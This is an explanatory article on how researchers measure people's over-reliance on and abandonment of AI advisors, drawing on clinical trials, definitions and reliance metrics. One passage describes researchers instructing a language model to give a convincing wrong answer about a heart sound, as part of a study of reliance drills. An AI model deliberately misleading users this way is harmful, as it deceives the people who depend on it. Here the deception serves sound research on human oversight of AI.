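# Measuring over-reliance on AI systems and abandonment of them in human trials

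## What reliance and abandonment mean and why they are measured

Reliance on an AI system is the observable behaviour of adopting its output or handing it a task. People can rely on a system too much, by following it when it errs, or too little, by ignoring it or no longer using it when it would have helped. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction measure both failures. They mostly run experiments in which people make decisions with an AI system and the researchers already know which of its outputs are right and which are wrong. They also use records of everyday use.

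A trial of ear diagnosis shows the possible outcomes. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 doctors (three professors and ten residents) look at 100 images of the eardrum and diagnose each as one of two diseases or neither. Three months later the doctors saw the same images in a new order, this time with the diagnosis of an image-recognition model that was right on 95 of the 100.

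In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the model's. The doctor then adopted the model's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right 379 times and wrong 16 times. In the other 104, the doctor rejected it and ended with the right diagnosis 33 times and a wrong one 71 times. Those 71 can include rejections of wrong advice, because with three options the doctor and the model can both be wrong. But the model erred on only five images, which makes 65 readings across 13 doctors, and the 16 wrong acceptances and 33 justified rejections account for 49 of them. That leaves at most 16 readings in which both were wrong, so the doctor rejected a right diagnosis in at least 55 of the 71.

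| | Doctor adopted the model's diagnosis | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 379 | at least 55 |
| Model wrong | 16 | 33 ended right, at most 16 ended wrong |

Participants in this trial could not abandon the tool, because the model's diagnosis came with every image. In a clinic, a doctor can stop opening the tool.

### The basic terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual definition of over-reliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system where delegation is undesirable. The 16 wrong acceptances in the ear trial fit the first part of this definition. The second covers cases such as letting a chatbot settle a career decision, where no answer key exists. In both cases the researcher has to state the standard of judgement. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar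 and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis from Microsoft, explains why. Someone who accepts a rare error from a system with an excellent record has over-relied if judged by the outcome, but has behaved sensibly if judged by what they could have expected beforehand.

Under-reliance is rejecting or not seeking AI help that would have improved the result. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first decision to an incorrect one even though the AI's suggestion was correct.

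Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it helps and not when it harms. A good score does not prove that reliance was appropriate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people who accept everything from an accurate system perform well without judging any of its advice. In the ear trial, every group of doctors improved with the model, and the junior residents improved most, from 54% to 87% correct. Even with its help, all three groups averaged below the 95% that the model reached alone, so a doctor who copied every output would have beaten all three averages while repeating all five of the model's errors. Such a doctor would lack discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones.

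Non-use means never consulting an available tool, or not consulting it on a given task. At Penda Health, a care provider in Kenya, clinicians had an AI consultation tool inside their records system. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026) reports that they used it in 47% of visits eight months after its introduction. Some clinicians bypassed it because they felt confident about the patient's complaint. That was under-reliance only if the tool would have improved those visits, which the usage rate doesn't measure.

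Abandonment means stopping use of a tool after trying it, either for the rest of a session or for good. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) distinguished it from never having used the tool. They surveyed 598 general practitioners about software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, and found that 240 were current users, 136 had stopped and 222 had never started. A survey that asked only about current use would have combined the last two groups, although only the former users had experience of the product. People do not always stop because they judge the AI to be poor. The former users most often cited a lack of support from their practice (32%) and worries about legal liability (28%). Only 10% cited a lack of benefit, and 65% meant to use a scribe again. Sometimes people stop because they no longer need the tool. In *GP perspectives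 on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* (2026), several doctors stopped using a prescribing aid after absorbing its main message. Abandonment also differs from attrition, which is leaving the study, because a participant can stop using the AI and still stay to the end.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the system form an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort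 than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people who trust a system rely on it, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

Definitions of trust still vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which Lee and See would class as an intention. It still distinguishes trust from reliance, which it defines as whether people act on the advice.

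A pilot experiment with 59 nurses and nine physicians shows how far clinicians' ratings of AI advice can differ from what they do with it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave each participant 21 short fictional cases with an AI recommendation, ten of them right and 11 deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. The average of the three ratings was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations, so on the questionnaire alone these clinicians seem to have been sensitive to bad advice. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%, or 13% excluding cases where time ran out and the researchers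 counted silence as rejection).

The figures do not prove that individuals recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The averages combine many people and cases, and the wrong advice was given on different cases from the correct advice, so the cases themselves may explain some of the gap in ratings. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. The experiment does show that lower trust ratings can occur alongside frequent acceptance of advice.

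People can trust one advisor more but rely more on another. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers discouraged them from approaching the experts. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found that self-report and behaviour disagreed in several studies. It also found that self-report was still the most common measure, often with home-made scales that make results hard to compare. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that behaviour is a poor measure of an attitude, just as a questionnaire is a poor measure of behaviour. Researchers need to observe people's decisions to learn whether they follow a system, and may also need self-reports to learn why.

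### From autopilots to AI advisors

The distinction between relying too much and too little on automation predates modern AI. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley separated misuse, or over-reliance on automation, from disuse, its neglect or underuse. They also described abuse, in which managers and designers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people left to run it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

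Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one of every thousand cases, an alarm that catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in 1% of normal cases will give about ten false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarm will also miss the real faults it detects.

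Researchers often explain misuse by automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation research. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) describes its two forms: errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Automation bias is a proposed explanation for the behaviour called over-reliance.

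The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so the percentages do not carry over to hospital practice.

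The "automation" in automation bias may not matter much. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021), physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Some over-reliance on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow advice.

Psychologists had been studying that pull for decades using the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" answers a question, sees an "advisor's" answer, and then gives a final one. The judge might estimate the distance between two cities, with another participant as the advisor. AI trials use the same set-up with the AI as advisor, and they became common around 2020, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation,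 identified the features the explanation had highlighted to show that they had read it, and predicted again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a similar sequence.

The first answer is meant to distinguish reliance from coincidence. In 801 of the 1,300 readings in the ear trial, doctor and model had agreed before the doctor saw the model's output, so later agreement would not have shown that the model influenced the doctor. But doctors' answers can also change for reasons other than the model's output. In 33 of those 801 readings, a doctor dropped a correct diagnosis that the model shared. Yi and colleagues attribute this to doctors varying between sessions, which were three months apart. That variation, along with anything the doctors learned in between, must also explain some of the changes that look like reliance. Most trials avoid this problem by collecting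 both answers within minutes.

### Why both failures matter

Organisations commonly guard against AI errors by having a person make the final decision. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) describes these users as the last line of defence against AI failures. A person who over-relies on the AI no longer provides that defence, even though they still formally make the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented, although they were competent to look the cases up. The researchers also say that habitual use may, over time, erode the skills that checking requires, which is a step towards dependence.

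Under-reliance is less visible than over-reliance and can do more harm. In the ear trial, doctors adopted a wrong diagnosis from the model 16 times and rejected a correct one at least 55 times. Junior residents who overruled the model were right in only 8 of 48 cases. The balance between the two errors depends on how accurate the system is, and the trial probably overstates its accuracy because the researchers kept only images on which two specialists had fully agreed, which removed many of the hard ones. People who abandon a system also lose its benefit in every later case. If the tool is itself a safeguard, such as an alarm or an automatic second reading, switching it off removes that protection.

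Each failure can also contribute to the other. Passi and colleagues describe how users misjudge a system's abilities early on, lose trust as it disappoints them, and then abandon it. A designer who wants to prevent abandonment therefore has a reason to care about over-reliance in the first weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not expect the problem to shrink as AI systems improve, because a more capable system's errors are more convincing and so harder to detect. That is plausible, but it concerns only over-reliance. If a system is rarely wrong, people have fewer occasions to over-rely on it, and each rejection is more likely to be a mistake. Better AI would then shift the expected harm towards under-reliance without making the remaining errors any easier to catch.

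### What reported incidents can and cannot tell

One possible way to estimate how often people over-rely on AI is to count reports of harm. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 entries from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) received each entry's title and description, with identical instructions to classify whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The instructions excluded scams, privacy violations and plain malfunctions. An entry counted only if all three models classified it as over-reliance, and 147 entries (11%) met that standard. The yearly number rose as AI spread, and over-reliance made up a sustained share of all incidents.

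One of the researchers then coded 100 entries without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models agreed on 78, which gives a kappa of 0.53 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The researcher confirmed 70% of the entries the models had flagged. The published figures imply that the researcher also saw over-reliance in 11 of the 63 sampled entries that the models had cleared. If that proportion held for all 1,192 cleared entries, the models would have missed about 200 cases, more than they found. This estimate is rough because the researchers describe the sample as half flagged and half cleared but report that 37% was flagged. They consider the labels good enough for describing trends but not for stronger quantitative claims.

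The 11% is a share of reported incidents, and even perfect labels would not make it a rate of over-reliance. What people report depends on how visible the harm was and how much attention AI was getting that year. Rising counts may reflect more use, more reporting or more over-reliance, and the database cannot separate them. It will also seldom include a patient whose doctor ignored a correct AI diagnosis. Above all, it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate, which is how often people encountered a wrong output. That count must include the times they noticed the error and discarded it, which rarely become incidents. In an experiment, researchers can count those occasions because they know what the AI showed and when it was wrong.

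## Designing a trial that can detect over-reliance

A trial can detect over-reliance only if people see wrong AI output on problems they could have solved better without it. How researchers arrange this affects how much over-reliance they find and what they can conclude from it.

Qazi and colleagues had to make most of these decisions for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short fictional cases). They were free to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside conventional reference material. A random half of the physicians saw the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers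 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice.

### When participants see the advice, and whether they must

In an answer-first design, such as the judge-advisor set-up, people answer, see the advice and may then revise their answer. In an advice-first design, they have the AI's output from the start.

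Recording a first answer lets researchers find the cases in which wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, which *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) calls negative consultations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites it, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and dropped 23 right ones. If they had seen CORA's answer first, researchers would have learned only their final accuracy, 83%, and missed the 23 losses. Even with a first answer, researchers can't attribute every loss to wrong advice, because the published counts imply that CORA was right in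 six of the 23 cases.

Asking participants for their own answer first changes their behaviour. They can compare the AI's advice with that answer, which they may also want to defend. The physicians in Chanda's study also had to judge whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, which is more checking than many would do in a busy clinic. An answer-first trial may therefore understate over-reliance on a tool that normally shows its answer straight away.

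Some tools leave no natural moment for participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates its suggested diagnoses as doctor and patient talk. An advice-first design is the realistic choice for such a tool, but it can't identify which individuals the AI misled. Estimating how people would have answered on their own also requires a group without the advice.

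If a trial always displays the AI's output, every participant sees every wrong output, which makes the most of a small sample. But participants then can't choose not to use the AI, a choice that in practice protects some people from bad advice and deprives others of good advice. Making consultation optional keeps that choice in the trial but weakens the measured effect. NEJM Clinician, which summarised the Qazi trial for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Comparing the participants who consulted it with those who didn't would be a mistake, since they may differ in skill or in how hard they found the case. It is safer to compare the groups as the researchers assigned them and to log which outputs each participant opened.

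### Planted or natural errors

A planted error is a wrong output that researchers insert deliberately. Planting errors lets them control how many errors participants see and how serious those errors are. They can also show the same case with correct advice to some participants and wrong advice to others. Qazi and colleagues used the same six vignettes in both groups, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the gap in scores. The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

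How hard the errors are to spot matters as much as their number. Accepting an error that nobody could have caught is little evidence of a person's judgement, and an absurd error tests only whether people are reading. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the Qazi trial's public record, describes errors that are subtle and clinically significant but that trained doctors should be able to identify. Researchers can check that errors are detectable by piloting the cases with similar professionals who don't have AI and confirming that most get them right.

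Language models make such errors easy to produce. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user with a short and convincing explanation. Asked which heart disorder causes a wide splitting of the second heart sound, it answered aortic stenosis and gave a plausible mechanism. The right answer is atrial septal defect, which the model usually gave without the instruction. An error written to persuade may be harder to catch than a model's ordinary mistakes, so the rate at which people accept planted errors may not match the rate at which they accept ordinary ones.

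Natural errors avoid this problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions from existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading and detecting deception. They kept the questions on which the model was least confident, mostly the bottom tenth of each test. Some participants, recruited online, answered these alone, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions used for the final analysis, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% with this help. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five).

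Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance, but it is weak evidence for it. Participants did no worse on average when the model was wrong, and may have done slightly better, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. Some people may have abandoned right answers while others gained, but an average can't show this when participants see the advice first. The 12.1-point difference between the two gains is also uncertain. Based on the published p-values, it is about 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of two. The questions the model got wrong may also have been harder for people than the ones it got right. The Qazi trial held the cases fixed and changed only the advice, so its gap can be attributed to the errors. The natural-error study shows only that the help came mostly from right suggestions, and that participants showed no clear improvement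 on the questions where the model needed correcting.

Choosing low-confidence questions had the practical benefit of showing each participant twice as many errors. The model was wrong on 62% of the selected questions, compared with 31% of the full test set. But the selection leaves out most of the errors a model makes confidently, which may be the ones people find hardest to question.

### How many errors a trial needs

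The number of decisions a trial must collect is the number of wrong outputs it needs divided by the AI's error rate. Suppose researchers want 100 wrong outputs, enough to estimate how often people accept them to within about ten percentage points. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, they need about 100 / 0.20 = 500 decisions. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they need about 100 / 0.02 = 5,000. Trials that rely on the AI's natural errors therefore need more decisions as the model improves.

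A trial actually needs more decisions than that, because people often fail on the same problems as the AI. In the dermatology study, the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians' first answer was right in only 48 of those 92, and wrong advice could make them give up a right answer only in those cases. They kept it in 31 (65%), with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 51% to 78%. Chanda and colleagues then split the 48 by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer. Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and 2 of 25 without it. The contrast is striking, but it is based on only 48 of the study's 736 decisions.

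If people would have been right alone on about half of the AI's errors, as in that study, the requirement doubles:

| AI error rate | Decisions needed for 100 wrong outputs | Decisions needed for 100 wrong outputs that people would have got right alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Repeated decisions by the same person add less information than decisions by different people, since someone who accepts one wrong output is more likely to accept the next. If each participant sees *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's responses is *r*, then 100 responses to wrong outputs give about as much information as 100 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent responses. With ten wrong outputs per person and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 53. Recruiting more people is usually better than giving each person more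 cases.

Researchers who plant errors can set the error rate as high as they like, but frequent errors teach participants to be suspicious. A doctor who catches one bad recommendation will probably examine the next more closely, and may start rejecting good ones. The trial would then understate how readily people accept a rare error in ordinary work, and overstate how often they reject correct advice. Three experiments have used error rates well above those of any product a hospital would buy. In the Qazi trial, half of the recommendations offered to the affected physicians were wrong, and in the Choudhury experiment slightly more than half. In the mammography experiment recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share was about a quarter.

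Researchers can test whether errors make participants suspicious of later advice by randomising the position of the errors and comparing responses to the first error with responses to later ones. They can also compare how participants treat correct advice in the group that sees errors and the group that doesn't. The Qazi design permits this second comparison because the physicians given flawed advice also received three unaltered recommendations, although the overall averages combine vignettes with flawed and unaltered advice.

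Researchers can keep errors rare for each person by recruiting more people. If each participant makes 40 decisions and two involve planted errors, the error rate is 5%, and 50 participants would supply 100 wrong outputs. That still takes 2,000 decisions, as many as a trial would need with natural errors at the same rate. Planting errors therefore saves money only if researchers accept an unrealistically high error rate, though it still lets them choose cases that people would have gotten right without the AI.

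### Payment and feedback

Participants on a flat fee lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer, while checking it takes time. A bonus for each correct answer encourages checking, but a bonus for speed discourages it. Neither bonus reproduces the stakes of clinical practice, where a mistake can hurt a patient or lead to a lawsuit. Cusacovich and colleagues did not pay their 13 physicians, which left professional interest as the main motive and probably attracted people who were curious about AI. Researchers should use the same payment scheme for every group and report it, because a difference in acceptance between two trials may come from the pay.

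Feedback affects what a trial measures. If participants learn after each case whether the AI was right, they can work out where it fails, so the trial measures learning as well as initial reliance. A trial of how people treat a new system should withhold the answers until the end. A trial of whether people adapt over time should give feedback, preferably when participants would get it in the real job. A general practitioner, for example, may not find out that a diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

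What participants hear about the AI beforehand matters for the same reason. If researchers tell participants that the AI is highly accurate and then make it wrong half the time, participants who accept its advice may be responding sensibly to false information.

### What the comparison group can show

Flawed advice lowered scores in the Qazi trial by a raw difference of 84.9 − 73.3 = 11.6 percentage points, and by an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the score, such as a physician's experience or the difficulty of a case. With 22 physicians per group, random assignment can leave one group somewhat stronger by chance. The adjustment widened the gap, so the physicians with flawed advice probably had a slight advantage on the factors in the model, which the trial's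 abstract does not list. Adjustment also widened the gap in accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis, which was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three had planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the adjusted loss on them was about 28 points. If 70% of physicians consulted the model on those vignettes and the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was about 40 points. Both figures are rough and would change if suspicion spread to the other vignettes.

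Two public records of the trial list different weights for the composite score. The best final diagnosis earns 2 points in the April 2025 registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), but 18 in the record that MedPath reproduces, where the other components are worth about a point each. The heavier weight makes the score far more sensitive to a single wrong suggestion, so there is good reason to report the accuracy of the final diagnosis separately, as Qazi and colleagues did.

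A larger limitation is that both groups had access to AI, so the trial compares flawed advice with unaltered advice and cannot show how either compares with no advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 80% on these vignettes, the planted errors pulled them below their own ability, and they over-relied in the full sense. If they would have scored 60%, the physicians with flawed advice still did better than they would have without AI, and part of the 14-point loss is help they didn't get. An earlier trial by Qazi's team did have a group without AI. According to their university, LUMS in Lahore, physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71% and those with conventional resources 43%. Because the 43% comes from a separate trial, it can't be used as the unaided score here, but it makes a low unaided score a real possibility.

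Including an unaided group lets researchers tell whether wrong AI advice merely fails to help people or makes them less accurate than they would be without AI. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. A trial that tests a reminder to check the AI, such as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doesn't need an unaided group because it can compare people with and without the reminder.

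Cusacovich and colleagues used their unaided group to measure how often physicians make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. Their 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, 140 with the assistant's suggestions on screen and 120 with the assistant running but hidden. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of the unaided consultations, and physicians made the matching mistake in 19 (40%). The 57% alone would therefore overstate over-reliance, because much of the agreement came from doctors and the AI making the same mistakes independently.

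Visible advice might have caused the excess of about 17 points, but the trial was too small to establish this. The adjusted interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 17 points, a trial needs about 140 consultations with wrong advice in each group, even if they can all be treated as independent. This trial had about 50. Because the assistant was wrong in 38% of consultations, a large enough trial would need around 740 consultations in total. If the assistant were wrong 2% of the time, it would need 14,000.

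### Realistic tasks and participants

Over-reliance depends on who is checking and what checking involves. Xu's participants were lay people recruited online. The researchers warn that experts might perform very differently on the specialist questions. Someone who lacks the knowledge to check an answer can do little more than judge it by its appearance. If the tool is for radiologists, a trial on students or online workers measures a different problem, though it can be a cheap way to refine the procedure.

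Realism also depends on time pressure, interruptions and the effort of looking things up. The pathology experiment varied time pressure as well as AI support to test whether haste increases automation bias. Cusacovich and colleagues replaced written vignettes with a spoken consultation in which the doctor had to decide what to ask. They also barred both groups from using outside reference material. This isolates the assistant's effect, but it leaves the unaided group worse equipped than doctors at work, so it may overstate the AI's benefit.

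The mix of easy and hard cases can determine a trial's result. The same study deliberately used 40 difficult cases. Overall, the assistant added 12 percentage points to the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one. The gain was 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases, but doctors did 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. Part of this contrast is probably an artefact of how the researchers ranked difficulty. They used the unaided physicians' performance, so a case on which those few physicians happened to do badly would count as hard and also make the assistant look helpful. Ranking the cases beforehand, with a separate group of doctors, avoids this. A trial meant to predict everyday effects also needs easy and hard cases in roughly their everyday proportions.

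### Deception and debriefing

People who join a trial with planted errors consent without knowing its central feature. Researchers can limit the deception by telling participants that the AI may make mistakes and withholding only that some are deliberate. Trials that use natural errors don't need this deception, so Cusacovich and colleagues could openly describe the tool and the random assignment when they recruited participants.

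Registering a trial in advance is good practice, but it can reveal planted errors to participants. The public part of the Qazi trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, posted before the planned start, stated that some recommendations would contain deliberately flawed information. Any physician who looked up the trial could have read this. The registry also has a hidden field for intervention details, which is the better place to describe planted errors.

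A debriefing should begin by asking participants whether they suspected anything, because their answers lose their value once they know some outputs were false. The researchers can then identify the false outputs and give the right answers. This matters most with professionals, who might otherwise take an invented medical fact back to work. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data, and researchers may ask them not to reveal the false outputs to colleagues who have yet to take part. Hunter and colleagues add that people need to hear that AI can also notice things they would overlook. Otherwise, they may learn to ignore it.

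### Reliance drills

An organisation can also plant errors in the AI output its staff use in their normal work. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to employees to see who clicks. Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients. In about one of every thousand drafts, the assistant would introduce a small but medically important mistake. A doctor who corrects or reports the mistake would pass. If the doctor tried to send the draft with the mistake still in it, the system would block the message and flag the doctor as possibly over-reliant.

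Investigators first decide what kind of mistake to introduce and assess the risk. They then run the drill, check for harm and correct any over-reliance they found, starting with a simple warning and moving to training if it recurs. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the work or withdraw the AI.

This design is attractive because it is realistic. Staff do their own jobs, under their usual workload and with a system they know, and the errors can be as rare as real ones. Hunter and colleagues also expect organisations to have commercial and legal motives for using it. Insurers may charge less to a company that tests its staff, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency to over-rely on them.

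A planted mistake could reach a patient. Blocking the email prevents that in the example, and doctors could suspend drills during urgent work. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment, where they are much less realistic. Drills can also damage morale if employees feel that their employer may trick them at any moment. Some staff might switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor, and others might become so wary that they reject good advice.

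The paper proposes a trial to test whether drills reduce over-reliance. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, either without AI, with AI, or with AI and a drill consisting of one or two planted errors followed by immediate feedback. Questions with planted errors would not count towards the score. If students given the drill did worse overall than those with ordinary AI help, that would suggest the drill had made them under-reliant. An optional fourth group would see the planted errors without feedback, to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the errors.

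When planted mistakes are rare, a drill provides little information about any one person. If about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted mistake, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see about 12 a year. Even a doctor who catches 95% of such mistakes would have a 46% chance of missing at least one of the 12, so a single miss is a poor reason to send someone on a course. Together, 200 doctors would produce about 2,400 results a year, enough to estimate how often the hospital's doctors miss planted mistakes and to see whether that rate changes.

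## Calculating reliance from people's decisions

In an answer-first trial, researchers record whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were each right, so every decision has eight possible outcomes. Most measures of reliance divide a count of some of these outcomes by a count of others, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from the choice of denominator.

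An invented example makes the differences visible. Suppose a group of people make 200 yes-or-no decisions in such a trial.

- In 110 decisions, the person and the AI are both right at first, and 108 of these end right.
- In 50, the person is wrong and the AI is right, and 30 end right.
- In 20, the person is right and the AI is wrong, and 8 end right.
- In 20, both are wrong, and 1 ends right.

### Eight outcomes, three sets of labels

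Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling these outcomes in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The three-digit codes in the table show whether the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Outcome | Decisions in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
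|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 108 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| 110 | 2 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 011 | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | 20 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 101 | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
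| 100 | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 001 | 1 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | 19 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view compares the AI's advice with the person's final answer and ignores their first answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this can count people as relying on the AI when they already agreed with it. Their appropriateness view therefore counts only the four outcomes in which the first answer and the advice differ. It excludes even cases where the person abandons an answer that the AI shared, because the researchers doubt that such a change has anything to do with reliance.

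The dominance view keeps all eight outcomes and sorts them by whether the result was good or bad. In this view, "over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, so someone who drops a wrong answer for right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". The term can be misleading because over-reliance is always a mistake in the other two views.

### The main measures

In these formulas, each code stands for the number of decisions with that outcome.

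| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate: how often the final answer matches the AI's | (111 + 011 + 100 + 000) / all decisions | 169/200 = 84.5% |
| Switch rate: how often people who disagree adopt the AI's answer | (011 + 100) / (011 + 010 + 100 + 101) | 42/70 = 60% |
| Over-reliance rate: how often people end up with the AI's wrong answer | (100 + 000) / all decisions with wrong advice | 31/40 = 77.5% |
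| Under-reliance rate: how often people end up wrong despite right advice | (110 + 010) / all decisions with right advice | 22/160 = 13.75% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR): how often right advice corrects a wrong answer | 011 / (011 + 010) | 30/50 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR): how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice | 101 / (101 + 100) | 8/20 = 40% |

The codes are enough for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers must be the same. With more options, as in the ear trial's three diagnoses, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Researchers then have to compare the actual answers, not just whether each was right.

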